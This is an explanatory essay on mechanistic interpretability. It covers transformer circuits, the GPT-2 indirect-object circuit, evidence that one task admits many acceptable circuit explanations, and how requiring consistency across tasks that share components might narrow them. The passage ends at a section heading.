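# Circuit component reuse across tasks as a constraint on explanations of neural networks

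## Circuits, tasks and the argument from shared components

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how trained neural networks compute their outputs. Training adjusts a network's millions or billions of numbers until its outputs are right, but nobody writes the procedure those numbers carry out, so researchers try to work it out afterwards. They mostly study one behaviour at a time. They pick a narrow task, such as completing a sentence with the right person's name, find a small part of the network (a *circuit*) that produces the behaviour, and say what each piece of the circuit does.

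Several incompatible explanations of how a network performs one task can pass the same tests. Comparing explanations across tasks may help rule some out, because a network has a limited number of components and seems to use some of them for more than one task. If the explanations of two tasks both include a component, they should describe it in the same way. If their descriptions can't be reconciled, at least one explanation is wrong. How well this method works depends on facts about real networks.

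### Heads, MLP blocks and the residual stream

Most of the language-model evidence comes from transformers, the network design behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. A transformer language model takes text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives every token in its vocabulary a score, the *logit*, for how likely it is to come next. To compute these scores, the model keeps a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers, for each position in the text. Each vector starts as a representation of the token at its position, and every layer adds to it. The model then converts the final vector at the last position into logits.

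Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, called this running vector the *residual stream*. They think of it as a communication channel: the stream does no computing of its own, and the layers exchange information only through it. If one leaves out some normalisation steps, layer $i$ does the following:

$$x_{i+1} = x_i + \sum_{h} h(x_i) + \mathrm{MLP}(x_i^{\mathrm{mid}})$$

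Here $x_i$ is the stream as it enters the layer, the sum runs over the layer's attention heads, and $x_i^{\mathrm{mid}}$ is the stream after the heads add their outputs.

An *attention head* moves information between positions. At each position, the head forms a query and compares it with a key from every position up to that point. Better matches get larger shares of attention, and the shares add up to one. The head then takes a value from each position, mixes the values in those proportions and adds the result to the stream. Elhage and colleagues point out that this process splits cleanly between the query and key matrices, which determine where the head attends, and the value and output matrices, which determine what information it moves. An *MLP block* (for multi-layer perceptron, a small conventional network) works on each position separately. In their survey of the field, *Understanding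 AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) say that these blocks often transform features and retrieve factual knowledge.

Because the stream is a sum, a researcher can remove or exchange one head's contribution without directly changing the other terms, though later components will read the altered stream and may behave differently. Most circuit studies name heads and MLP blocks as their *components*. Some use smaller units, either single neurons or learned features, which are usually directions in activation space. Single neurons often respond to several unrelated concepts, as Barez and colleagues explain, and this has pushed researchers towards features.

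### Ablation and patching

A *task*, in this literature, is a set of prompts with a measured behaviour. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) introduced the best-known one, indirect object identification. After the prompt "Matthew and Robert had fun at the school. Robert gave a ring to", the next word should be "Matthew", the name that is not the subject of the second sentence. Wang and colleagues generated such prompts from 15 templates with random names, places and objects, and gave them to GPT-2 small, the smallest version of a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. Their main measure was the *logit difference*, the score of the right name minus the score of the wrong one. Across 100,000 prompts it averaged 3.56, and the right name scored higher 99.3% of the time.

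GPT-2 small has 12 layers of 12 heads each and is very small by current standards. Researchers still use it as a test bed partly because it is convenient. In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) reported their main results on GPT-2 because it was the only model that all the earlier circuit-finding methods supported.

To *ablate* a component is to remove its contribution and observe how the behaviour changes. The crude way is to set its output to zero. Wang and colleagues got noisy results from this, perhaps because zero is an arbitrary value and later components may rely on a head's usual output as a constant. They instead replaced the output with its average over sentences that had the same template but three unrelated names, so that no name was the natural answer. The average keeps the information those sentences share, such as that a name belongs here, but loses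 what varies between them, such as which name it is.

*Patching* replaces a component's output with its output on another prompt. Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023), in *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, explain it with two prompts that differ in one word. In prompt A, Robert gives the ring, so the answer is "Matthew". In prompt B, Matthew gives it, so the answer is "Robert". The researcher runs the model on B but inserts one head's output from A. If the prediction shifts towards "Matthew", that head carries information the model uses to choose between the names.

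*Path patching* can show whether a head affected the answer directly or through a later head, which a plain patch cannot. The researcher first runs both prompts and stores every output. The researcher then runs B again, replacing the sending head's output with its output from A and holding every later head at its stored value from B, except for one chosen receiver, which is recomputed. In a final run on B, the researcher replaces only the receiver's output with the recomputed one. Any change in the logits must then be due to the sender's effect on that receiver.

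### The circuit for indirect objects

An *explanation* of a task has two parts, which *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) calls the "where" and the "what". The "where" is the circuit, a subset of the network's components and of the connections between them. The "what" gives each component a *role*, a description of what it computes, such as "copies the token it attends to". For small networks, the paper defines a role exactly, as a rule for translating activations into the values of a variable in a simple algorithm. The translation must commute with the computation, meaning that running the network one step and then translating gives the same result as translating first and then running the algorithm one step.

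No one has met that standard for a language model of any size, but Wang and colleagues' account of the indirect object task has the same two parts. Their circuit contains 26 heads in seven classes and works in three steps.

1. **Duplicate detection.** At the second "Robert", two *duplicate token heads* attend back to the first "Robert" and write its position into the stream. Two *induction heads* arrive at the same information by a detour. Earlier *previous token heads* have already left a trace of "Robert" on the word after it, "had", and the induction heads find that trace.
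2. **Inhibition.** At the last word, "to", four *S-inhibition heads* attend to the second "Robert" (S is for subject) and pick up the news of the duplication. What they write goes into the queries of the heads in the next step and steers those heads' attention away from "Robert". They send both the name and its position, and the position has the larger effect.
3. **Copying.** Three *name mover heads*, also at "to", attend to the names earlier in the sentence and copy what they attend to into the prediction. With "Robert" suppressed, most of their attention falls on "Matthew".

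Wang and colleagues found these heads in the reverse order. They first identified the name movers by path-patching every head's direct route to the logits. Then they looked for the heads that most changed the name movers' queries, then for the heads that fed those, and continued backwards. Two classes of heads did not fit this simple account. A pair of *negative name movers* lower the score of the name they attend to, possibly as a hedge against confident mistakes. And when the team ablated all three name movers at once, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because other heads took over the copying. The team identified eight of these and named them *backup name movers*.

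The evidence for these roles is strongest for copying. Wang and colleagues took the residual stream at a name's position, applied a name mover head's value and output matrices to simulate the head attending fully to that position, and converted the result into logits. The name was among the top five tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. For duplicate detection, their evidence was mostly attention patterns, including patterns on sequences of random tokens, and they say they skipped further checks for lack of time.

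### Faithfulness and its limits

A circuit is *faithful* if it reproduces the full network's behaviour on the task when researchers ablate or patch everything outside it. Let $F(M)$ be the average logit difference of the whole model and $F(C)$ that of the circuit alone. Wang and colleagues measured $|F(M) - F(C)|$ at 0.46, which means their circuit kept 87% of the model's performance. This figure slightly overstates what the attention heads do on their own, because the team left all the MLP blocks in place when they tested the circuit. Their initial trials had shown that the model cannot do the task at all without the blocks after the first layer.

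It is also an easy test to pass. A smaller circuit, without the backup and negative name movers, had a gap of just 0.1. Wang and colleagues illustrate the problem with a network that has two redundant pathways, each sufficient alone for the behaviour. A circuit containing only one pathway would be faithful but would omit half of what the network does. They added a *completeness* test: for every subset $K$ of the circuit, removing $K$ from the circuit and removing $K$ from the whole model should do about equal damage, so that $|F(C \setminus K) - F(M \setminus K)|$ stays small. Their circuit passed when they chose $K$ at random or removed one class of heads at a time, but failed when they searched for the worst $K$, where the difference reached 3.09, nearly as large as the behaviour. A third test, *minimality*, requires every head in the circuit to make a difference under some choice of what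 else to remove. All 26 heads did, though for some the difference was barely 1%.

Other researchers use different criteria. Barez and colleagues report that "faithful" often means both necessary and sufficient for the behaviour, and that in practice circuits are rarely necessary, sufficient and small all at once. Much of the search for circuits is now automatic. A program called ACDC, for instance, works backwards through the connections from the output, patches each one, and deletes it if the behaviour changes by less than a threshold. The resulting circuit depends on the threshold and the order of deletion, and someone has to assign roles to its components afterwards.

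### The argument in four premises

An explanation is *acceptable* if it passes a stated set of tests for its task, and the acceptable set is everything that passes. The argument from shared components then runs:

1. One task leaves many acceptable explanations.
2. The same components serve several tasks.
3. Explanations of those tasks must agree about the components they share.
4. Some candidates that pass on one task fail this demand.

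So explaining several tasks jointly narrows the set of acceptable explanations, but it does not guarantee that only one will remain or that any remaining explanation is true.

Premise 1 would be false if current tests, or stricter ones that researchers could feasibly run, ruled out all but one explanation for each task. For it to be true, the remaining explanations must be incompatible, not just loosely different. Méloux and colleagues count two explanations as incompatible only if they address the same behaviour and simplify the network in the same way, but posit different algorithms or place the same algorithm in different parts of the network. They report incompatible explanations in very small networks, and Chen and colleagues report two nearly disjoint circuits for the indirect object task in GPT-2.

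Premise 2 would fail if a network used a separate set of components for every task. Merullo and colleagues raise this as the pessimistic case, in which having a circuit for every task would leave researchers no better off than having the full model. They argue against it by citing attention heads that contribute both to identifying indirect objects and to a task about the colours of objects. *Reuse* here means that a component causally affects performance on both tasks, not just that it is active in both. The premise would also fail, though less completely, if the tasks shared only components that nearly every prompt needs, such as an early MLP block, because the roles of those components may be too general to distinguish one explanation from another.

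Requiring explanations to agree about a shared component is fair only if the component does the same thing in every task. If a head copied names on one kind of prompt and did something unrelated on another, two correct explanations would disagree about it, and Premise 3 would be false. The requirement would still shrink the set of acceptable explanations, but it would exclude correct ones as well as incorrect ones. The induction heads in the indirect object circuit may be such a case. Researchers first described induction heads as continuing a repeated sequence by helping to predict "B" after "A B … A". In Wang and colleagues' circuit, their output serves as a pointer to the earlier position of "Robert". One broader description may cover both uses, or the heads may have two roles.

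Premise 4 could fail even if the others held. It would fail if every acceptable explanation of one task agreed about the shared components with at least one acceptable explanation of the other, because no candidate would then be ruled out. This could happen if the rival explanations did not involve the shared components, or if the roles they assigned were so vague ("passes on information about names") that they fitted anything. For the premise to hold, a role has to be definite enough that evidence from a second task could contradict it. "Copies people's names" is definite enough as a role for a name mover head. It fits the indirect object task, where every answer is a name and where Wang and colleagues ran their copying test only on names, but it would have to be dropped if the same head turned out to copy the word "blue".

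## One task, many acceptable explanations

Premise 1, that one task leaves many acceptable explanations, covers uncertainty about both the "where" and the "what". Several circuits may each produce the behaviour, and several sets of roles may fit any one of those circuits equally well. Ten circuits with ten possible sets of roles each would give a hundred explanations. The most complete evidence for both kinds of uncertainty comes from networks small enough for a program to try every candidate.

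### Every explanation of a tiny network

Méloux and colleagues trained small multi-layer perceptrons to compute XOR, a function of two binary inputs that outputs 1 when exactly one of them is 1. The network in their worked example has two hidden layers of three neurons. It clearly computes XOR, but how it does so is an open question, because there are many ways to build XOR out of simpler logic gates. One way is to check that at least one input is 1 and that the inputs are not both 1.

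They searched for explanations in two directions, the first of which started from circuits. Their program listed every set of neurons and connections that links the inputs to the output, and tested each one with the rest of the network deleted. Eighty-five circuits got every answer right. For each of these, the program tried to assign a logic gate to every neuron, working from the inputs towards the output. A gate fits a neuron if some threshold on the neuron's activation separates the cases where the gate outputs 1 from the cases where it outputs 0. When several gates fitted, the program kept them all and continued from each. The circuits had an average of 535.8 complete readings each, or 45,543 in total.

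Méloux and colleagues also worked in the other direction, starting with an algorithm, written as a logical formula, and looking for neurons that could hold its intermediate values. To test a placement of the formula in the network, they patched the chosen neurons with their values from a second input, made the same substitution in the formula, and compared the two outputs. A placement is perfect if the outputs agree for every pair of inputs. They tried only two formulas on the example network and found 159 perfect placements, with some for each formula.

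These tests exclude some candidates, but not enough. In a second network of the same size, the team tried all 56 formulas for XOR that the network was deep enough to implement, and only four had a perfect placement.

Méloux and colleagues list all 24 readings of one circuit in that second network. In twelve of them, the first neuron of the first hidden layer is a NAND gate, which outputs 0 only when both inputs are 1. In the other twelve it is a NOR gate, which outputs 1 only when both inputs are 0. The neuron can be read as either gate because the listed readings use different thresholds for its activation. The activation is lowest when both inputs are 1, higher when only one is, and highest when neither is. A threshold just above the lowest range makes the neuron a NAND gate, and a threshold just below the highest makes it a NOR gate. The neuron next to it can also be read as either gate,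 and whenever one of the two is NAND, the other is NOR.

There are many acceptable explanations partly because the gates must be binary. Both neurons in effect count how many inputs are 1, so a researcher who allowed variables with three values could describe them in one way, but this would not determine which circuit to choose.

When Méloux and colleagues widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit readings per network rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect placements from 8 to 3,700. The circuit figure for the larger networks is an undercount because the program skipped circuits that used more than about 70% of the network. No network had exactly one circuit reading, and fewer than 2% had exactly one perfect placement. Longer training and noisier training data changed the counts but still left multiple explanations. The counts fell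 when one network had to learn several gates at once.

XOR is an unusually weak test because a candidate has to be right on only four distinct inputs. A language task can supply thousands of different prompts, which should rule out more candidates, but a language model also has far more components and therefore far more candidates to begin with. The team also trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones. Its last few layers alone contained 3,209 circuits that reproduced the layers' output.

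### Two circuits for one task in GPT-2

Because nobody can list every circuit in a language model, Chen and colleagues built a search designed to find alternative circuits. They treat GPT-2 small as a graph of about 32,500 edges, each carrying the output of one component to the input of a later one. They hold candidate circuits to a stricter standard than most circuit studies do. They set everything outside the candidate to zero instead of patching in values from another prompt, so the candidate has to work alone. They call a circuit that meets this standard a *sheaf*.

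The search gives every edge $e$ a score $l_e$ and adjusts the scores by gradient descent, the same procedure that trains networks. It minimises a weighted sum of four penalties: for poor performance, for using many edges, for incompleteness, and for overlap with a circuit that an earlier search found. The last one is new:

$$\text{overlap penalty} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{e \in R} \sigma(l_e)$$

Here $R$ is the set of edges in the earlier circuit, $N$ is the number of edges in the whole graph, and $\sigma$ turns each score into a number between 0 and 1. The penalty grows as the new circuit relies more on edges from the earlier one.

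On the indirect object task, this produced two circuits, A with 1,158 edges and B with 1,289. Both scored the right name above the wrong one on every prompt. They shared 96 of the 2,351 edges that appear in either circuit, an overlap (*Jaccard index*) of 4.1%. The 96 shared edges are roughly double the 46 or so that two random sets of the same sizes would share, though Chen and colleagues call the overlap close to chance. On eight other benchmark tasks, the two circuits they found for each task overlapped by 5.1% to 11.0%, and every circuit scored above 91%.

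Chen and colleagues argue that A and B are both active during normal operation, so they reject the comparison with redundant pathways like the backup name movers that Wang and colleagues found in the same model. Backup heads do little until someone ablates the main heads, and then they take over. Other researchers have described similar compensation in other models under the name *hydra effect*.

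Their removal experiments support the distinction. Deleting A's edges from the full model reduced accuracy to 46.2%, and deleting B's reduced it to 45.8%, both slightly below the 50% expected from guessing between two names. The rest of the model did not compensate in either case. But these results also make it hard to see A and B as independent mechanisms. Deleting A leaves 1,193 of B's 1,289 edges in place, and B can do the task alone, yet the model fails. Either the 96 shared edges matter a great deal, or B works only when the rest of the network is inactive. A circuit that is sufficient in isolation may therefore not work as a backup in the intact network.

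The team then ran the search twenty times. Even without the overlap penalty, only 20 edges appeared in all twenty circuits, out of 6,560 that appeared in at least one. With the penalty, the common set shrank to 11 out of 7,382. Chen and colleagues conclude that the searches do not converge on a common core. Yet they also report that the model still gets over 90% of prompts right with only those 11 edges kept and everything else set to zero. So circuits of about a thousand edges can overlap very little and still share the few edges that account for most of the measured performance.

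### A circuit of three edges

Chen and colleagues looked for the smallest subset of those 11 edges that still did the task, and found one with three edges. The first runs from the input to the first MLP block, the second from that block to an attention head in layer 10, and the third from that head to the output. This chain alone scores 86.7%.

The three-edge circuit can't be using the mechanism Wang and colleagues described, which steers a later head's attention away from the repeated name. In this circuit, nothing reaches the head's queries or keys, so the words of the prompt don't affect where the head attends, and it can only collect a blend of all of them. The head may lower the score of whatever it collects, which would lower the repeated name's score more than the other name's. If so, the circuit gets most answers right by counting how often each name occurs.

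When Chen and colleagues removed any one of the three edges from the full model, accuracy stayed at 99.8% or higher. Removing any two lowered it to about 31%. Removing one edge already breaks the chain, so the drop after removing a second must involve more than the loss of this one path.

The three edges together looked harder to replace. Average accuracy fell to 52.3% when the team removed all of them from circuits it had already found, and a search that excluded them from the start found no circuit that scored above 80%. But when the team split the task into prompts that mention the person giving the ring first and prompts that mention that person second, the search found sparse circuits for each half that performed well without any of the three edges. Whether a component counted as essential therefore depended on which prompts the researchers grouped into one task.

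Chen and colleagues also offer a theory of why such alternatives exist. If the model behaves nearly linearly around a given input, each edge adds a small amount to the final scores, and a circuit gives the right answer if its edges add up to enough. Tens of thousands of edges form so many possible subsets that many very different ones will have almost the same sum. As long as the right name wins by some margin, small differences in the sum don't change the answer. Given the assumption of near-linearity, this proves that different faithful circuits exist, but not that the network uses any particular one.

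### Groups of neurons

A smaller experiment on newer models is consistent with this. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, studied three pretrained models with 1 to 1.7 billion parameters (Qwen3-1.7B, Llama-3.2-1B and Gemma-3-1B) using two-step questions such as "Who killed the father of the main character of The Lion King?" The model has to identify Simba first and then the answer, Scar.

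For each question, Yavuz chose 12 MLP neurons that had a large effect on the answer and patched in their values from the easier question of who the main character is. This made the model prefer "Simba" to "Scar", or the equivalent pair, in 28 of 32 cases. Patching 12 random neurons never had this effect.

Twelve neurons have only 4,096 subsets, so he tested every subset. The full group was rarely necessary. For the Lion King question, four neurons were enough in Qwen, seven in Gemma and eight in Llama. In 17 of the 28 cases (3 of 10 in Qwen, 7 of 10 in Llama and 7 of 8 in Gemma), two subsets with no neuron in common each changed the answer.

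The neurons' effects were nearly additive, with a scaled sum of their individual effects accounting for 84% to 90% of the variation between subsets. Under those conditions, any subset that contributes enough will push the model past its decision threshold, and more subsets will do so when the threshold is near. Consistent with this, Yavuz found separate subsets in 13 of the 15 cases where the model had been less sure of its answer and in 4 of the 13 where it had been more sure, although he chose the dividing point between the two groups after looking at some of the data.

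This was a pilot study of at most 11 questions per model. It bears on Premise 1 only indirectly, because a set of neurons that can change a model's answer need not be the set that produced it.

### How much of the multiplicity is real

Long lists of different circuits might exaggerate the problem, because a search program has to choose between edges that matter about equally. Its choices may differ from run to run even though the network does the same thing every time.

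In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) tested this with a simple copying task. The prompt contains a sequence of words, some unrelated words, and then the start of the sequence again. The model has to supply the word that came next the first time. They drew the words from four frequency bands, from rare to very common, plus a mixed control. They ran the ACDC search three times per condition on each of five models from the Pythia family, whose training data is public, and got 75 circuits.

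The models seem to copy rare and common words in much the same way, even though the circuits for them differ in many edges. In the largest model, circuits for different word-frequency bands overlapped by only 36.6% on average, but circuits for the same band overlapped by only 38.5%, so most of the difference was noise from the search. The remaining difference nearly disappeared when the researchers tested what the edges did. Edges found in the circuits for just one band improved accuracy on the other bands by 81% to 97% as much as on their own band. In the four larger models, the edges found in at least three of the five conditions recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. When the researchers transplanted these models' internal state at a late layer from a prompt in one band to a prompt in another, the models gave the answer that belonged to the transplanted state at least 94%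 of the time.

To check that their tests could detect a real difference, they also trained small transformers on a task in which the first token determines whether the model should copy from the prompt or answer from a memorised table. Circuits for the two rules overlapped by 21%, and the edges specific to one rule did not help with the other.

These results weaken the inference that circuits with different edges implement different mechanisms. They also suggest a flaw in counting only the edges that appear in every circuit. In the largest Pythia model, the edges common to all five conditions recovered 13.7% of the full circuit's accuracy, while the edges common to most conditions recovered nearly all of it. A strict count like the one Chen and colleagues made over twenty searches could miss a core that most of the circuits share.

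In *Explanation Multiplicity*, Mahale (2026) searched GPT-2 small for circuits that perform the indirect object identification task, using 15,840 combinations of settings. The settings, all taken from published code, determined how to score edges, how to ablate, how to measure success, and how small a circuit to accept. Of these combinations, 7,561 produced a circuit, and the median pair of circuits shared 4% of their edges.

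To find out whether these circuits were interchangeable, Mahale compared which prompts each one got right. Two circuits agreed on 60% of prompts. But two circuits that are each right about half the time, independently of each other, will agree on about half the prompts by chance. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for this, was 0.015, where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. Mahale takes this as an answer to Bayat Makou and colleagues, because circuits with the same function would agree more often than chance.

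His answer is weaker than the number makes it look, because many of the circuits barely do the task. About a third have only ten edges, and the smallest circuits are right on roughly 51% of prompts. They would fail any reasonable test of faithfulness, so their disagreements are not evidence about *acceptable* explanations. The largest circuits reach 95% and agree with each other on 92% of prompts. Kappa stays near zero for them too, so their few mistakes fall on different prompts. This difference is real but small, and it is compatible with a shared mechanism plus some damage from the ablation. The largest circuits also contain 10,000 edges, nearly a third of the network. Mahale studied one model and one task and varied every setting at once. Bayat Makou and colleagues kept the search method fixed and varied the words.

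A stricter test also left less room for alternative circuits when Chen and colleagues tried a method called Edge Pruning with two different goals. When the circuit only had to prefer the right name, the least similar pair of circuits overlapped by 6.4%. When it had to reproduce the model's probabilities for every possible next word, the figure was 34%. They suspect that the additional shared edges serve the model's output in general rather than this task.

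Bayat Makou and colleagues name three possible causes of variation between circuits. The search may be unstable, several small circuits may pass the same test although the network has only one mechanism, or the network may contain several mechanisms for one task. Their experiments directly support instability but can't distinguish between the other two. They say that would require targeted ablations of several of the rival circuits.

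Current tests accept incompatible explanations in both toy networks and language models, which is enough for Premise 1, whatever the cause. But the evidence is uneven between "where" the circuit is and "what" its parts do. The language-model studies count circuits, and much of the variation they find may be between interchangeable edges. The figures for rival roles within a single circuit come from the small XOR networks, where some of the rival roles arose because graded activations were forced into binary gates.

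### Why not pick the smallest circuit?

Méloux and colleagues doubt that simplicity, a common criterion for choosing between explanations that fit equally well, is enough to pick one. Here the simplest explanation would be the circuit with the fewest parts. They ask whether a researcher should reject an entirely different account of a network because it uses one more neuron than its rival. In their experiments, sparsity never narrowed the choice to one explanation. It also cannot distinguish between readings of the same circuit, since all 24 readings of the XOR circuit described above use the same neurons.

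In language models, which circuit counts as "smallest" also depends on how well the circuit must perform. In GPT-2, three edges are enough for 86% accuracy on the indirect object task. Reaching 90% takes more, and reaching nearly 100% may take a thousand. The ablation method affects circuit size too. Mahale attributes 78.8% of the variation in the size of his circuits to the combination of how he ablates a component and which altered prompts he takes replacement values from.

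There is also little reason to expect the network to use the smallest circuit. Ordinary training rewards right answers but doesn't require the network to produce them with as few components as possible. The full model can lose any one edge of the three-edge circuit almost without effect, and the circuit leaves out the duplicate detection that Wang and colleagues found evidence for in the model. Picking the smallest circuit here would mean picking a shortcut that works on most of the test prompts over an account of what the model does.

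### Whether uniqueness matters

One response is that explanations don't need to be unique. Méloux and colleagues set out this argument, which has a long history in the philosophy of science. On this view, an explanation is good enough if it lets people predict what a network will do and change its behaviour, even if a rival explanation would work equally well. Similarly, physicists use both the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics, which describe the world in different terms but give identical predictions.

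The same reply has come up in a dispute about Distributed Alignment Search, a method for finding the part of a network's activations that corresponds to a variable in an algorithm. Makelov and colleagues objected that intervening on such a part can activate a dormant pathway, one the network does not normally use. The resulting explanation would then misdescribe the mechanism. Wu and colleagues defended the method, in part by answering that the explanation still predicts the network's behaviour and gives control over it.

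The reply is right for some purposes. Someone who wants GPT-2 to stop identifying indirect objects can delete either of the two circuits that Chen and colleagues found, without knowing which is the better description.

But the rival explanations are guaranteed to agree only on what researchers have tested, because they all passed the same tests on the same prompts. Nobody needs an explanation to know what the network does on those prompts. Explanations are useful for prompts and interventions that no one has tried, where the rivals can disagree. If the three-edge circuit does work by counting names, it would have no clear preference when both names occur twice, while a circuit that suppresses the subject of the last sentence could still prefer one. To predict the model's answer to that prompt, a researcher has to know which circuit describes the model better.

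Control over a model's answers can also mislead. In a separate experiment, Yavuz asked a small Qwen model about capital cities and found 12 neurons whose removal cut its margin in favour of the right answer by 27%. Removing random neurons had no effect, and removing the same 12 had nearly the same effect on questions he had not used to choose them. But replacing their values with those from a question about a different city had no effect. The neurons were supplying an almost constant signal that the model needs for any of these questions, and he found no sign that they carried anything about a particular city. An explanation that called them the model's store of capitals would have been wrong, even though it would have given real control over the model's answers.

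Mahale raises a practical objection. The European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to document the systems' general logic, and circuits are an obvious source for that documentation. He used a fixed rule to turn each of his circuits into a short statement about which layers are responsible for the behaviour and how widely it is spread. The statements for two randomly chosen circuits differed 73.2% of the time. Much of this came from differences in circuit size. When he compared only circuits of equal size and looked only at the layers, the statements differed 27% of the time. Still, 47.9% of all the circuits placed the behaviour mainly in early layers and 43.6% in late ones. Two auditors with the same model and the same software could therefore file opposite accounts, and an engineer would change different parts of the network depending on which account they followed.

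## What the consistency requirement demands

Explanations of two tasks can agree about the components they share in a weak or a strong sense. They agree weakly if they don't contradict each other about any head that appears in both, and strongly if they form a single economical account. The weak requirement rules out few candidate explanations, and the strong one may rule out correct ones, so the argument from shared components depends on which requirement a researcher means.

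Méloux and colleagues define incompatibility only between explanations of the same behaviour. By that definition, an explanation of how a model identifies indirect objects never conflicts with an explanation of how it identifies colours, even if the two describe the same attention head in opposite ways. A consistency requirement therefore has to define conflict as disagreement about a component.

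The consistency requirement should also apply only to explanations that simplify the network in the same way. According to Méloux and colleagues, philosophers who defend *explanatory pluralism* hold that several explanations can coexist when they serve different goals or describe a system at different levels of detail. Two researchers don't disagree if one says that a head copies tokens and the other writes out the matrix multiplication that does the copying.

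### Four versions of the requirement

The requirement can take at least four forms, running roughly from weak to strong:

1. The *one-role rule*: a component that appears in the explanations of several tasks has the same role in all of them. If a head "copies the token it attends to" on the indirect object task, it does so on a task about colours too.
2. The *one-circuit rule*: a single circuit, with one role for each component, serves all the tasks. If the heads that Wang and colleagues found for indirect objects don't also make up the circuit for colours, at least one of the two explanations is wrong.
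3. The *transfer rule*: shared components have the same roles and also feed one another in the same way, so the account of one task predicts the results of interventions during another. Suppose the explanations of both tasks include the S-inhibition heads, which steer the name movers' attention, and the name movers themselves. Changing the output of the S-inhibition heads during the colour task should then redirect the name movers' attention there as well.
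4. The *economy rule*: the explanations of all the tasks, taken together, use as few components and roles as possible.

The order is only rough because the transfer rule lets two circuits differ outside their shared part, and the one-circuit rule does not. The economy rule also works differently from the others. They accept or reject a combination of explanations, whereas the economy rule ranks combinations by cost. One way to write the cost is

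$$\text{cost} = \Big|\bigcup_i C_i\Big| + \lambda\,\Big|\bigcup_i R_i\Big|$$

where $C_i$ is the set of components in the explanation of task $i$, $R_i$ is the set of roles it uses, and $\lambda$ is the price of one extra role in components. Suppose one combination uses ten heads and two roles, and another uses eight heads and four roles. The first costs $10 + 2\lambda$ and the second $8 + 4\lambda$, so the first is cheaper if $\lambda$ is above 1 and the second if it is below 1. Nothing about the network determines $\lambda$. The researcher has to choose it.

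### When two roles are the same

All four rules assume that a researcher can tell whether two roles are the same, but the wording of the roles is a poor guide. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, instead call two interpretations equivalent if every model that fits one also fits the other. They apply this criterion to whole models, but it carries over to single components, so two role descriptions are equivalent if every component that fits one would also fit the other.

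By this criterion, "copies people's names" and "copies any word" are different roles, since a head that copied only names would fit just the first. But a head that copies any word also copies names, so the roles don't contradict each other, and rejecting a pair of explanations over this difference would be too strict. It is more sensible to count two roles as agreeing if a single role could replace both and still pass the tests on both tasks. For example, if the head also copies colours, "copies any word" replaces "copies people's names". This policy needs a limit, because anyone can join two unrelated roles with an "or", and then no two explanations would ever conflict.

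Sun and Toneva also try to detect equivalence without specifying the interpretation. They change parts of a model outside its circuit, which produces variants that should have the same interpretation as the original. Then they check whether the model's internal activations resemble those of its own variants more than those of a second model. The score is 1 if the comparison does not distinguish the two models and 0 if the model's own variants are always closer.

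The score was first tested on six hand-built algorithms for a toy task, deciding whether ten numbers are a rearrangement of 1 to 10. The four algorithms based on sorting averaged 0.43 when compared with each other and 0.01 when compared with the two based on counting. So the score separated the two approaches well and also picked up differences between algorithms of the same kind.

They then compared two tasks within GPT-2: labelling words by part of speech and predicting the next token. Over all tokens, the score was 0.48. It was clearly higher when the next token was a closing bracket, closing quotation mark or sentence-ending punctuation mark, predictions they had expected to depend mostly on grammar. For articles and prepositions, it was no different from the overall score. Results like these can suggest which tasks are worth explaining together. But the method compares activations as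 a whole, so it can't show that a particular head has the same role in both tasks.

### Which explanations survive

Suppose $E_1$ and $E_2$ are the sets of acceptable explanations of two tasks. Each explanation $e$ consists of a circuit $C$ and a role $r(c)$ for every component $c$ in it. Under the one-role rule, the *joint set* contains the pairs that agree wherever they overlap:

$$J = \{(e_1, e_2) : e_1 \in E_1,\ e_2 \in E_2,\ r_1(c) = r_2(c) \text{ for every } c \in C_1 \cap C_2\}$$

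Here $=$ means that the two roles agree in the sense above. The other rules replace this condition with their own. The requirement *narrows* the explanations of task 1 if some member of $E_1$ appears in no pair in $J$.

The one-role rule can eliminate pairs of explanations without eliminating any explanation of either task. Suppose both tasks use a neuron whose test results fit either a NAND gate or a NOR gate, and nothing else is in doubt. Each task then has two acceptable explanations, which makes four pairs. The rule removes the two mixed pairs and leaves the two in which the neuron has the same role in both tasks. Settling the neuron's role for one task would then settle it for the other, but both readings are still available for each task.

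The joint set can also be empty, meaning that no explanation of task 1 agrees with any explanation of task 2. Either the candidates don't include the correct explanations, or the component has different roles on the two tasks. A researcher can't determine which from the rule alone.

There is also a loophole. If some acceptable explanation $e_2$ has no components in common with $e_1$, the two have nothing to disagree about, and the pair $(e_1, e_2)$ is in the joint set whatever roles $e_1$ assigns. One such partner is enough to save $e_1$, even if $e_1$ contradicts every other explanation of task 2. The one-role rule excludes $e_1$ only under a demanding condition:

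$$\text{for every } e_2 \in E_2 \text{ there is some } c \in C_1 \cap C_2 \text{ with } r_1(c) \neq r_2(c)$$

This puts Premises 1 and 4 in tension. Under Premise 1, each task has many acceptable explanations, which is why researchers want an additional constraint. But the more explanations task 2 has, the more likely it is that at least one is compatible with $e_1$, and the harder it is for Premise 4 to hold. Chen and colleagues found barely overlapping circuits in GPT-2, which suggests that this problem arises in practice. It may be less serious than their figures imply, because they counted shared edges, and two circuits with few edges in common can still share many heads.

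The loophole closes if a component is indispensable to both tasks. Suppose every acceptable explanation of task 2 includes a certain head. An explanation of task 1 that also includes this head must then give it a role that it has in at least one explanation of task 2. But the rule doesn't constrain explanations of task 1 that omit the head, so it can test every candidate only if the head is indispensable to task 1 as well. For this purpose, a single head that every acceptable circuit includes is more useful than dozens of heads that only some circuits share.

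The one-circuit rule closes the loophole by definition, since two circuits with nothing in common can't be the same circuit. The economy rule penalizes explanations that use separate circuits. The transfer rule leaves the loophole open, because an account of one task gives no predictions about components it doesn't include.

### Restricting candidates and asking more questions

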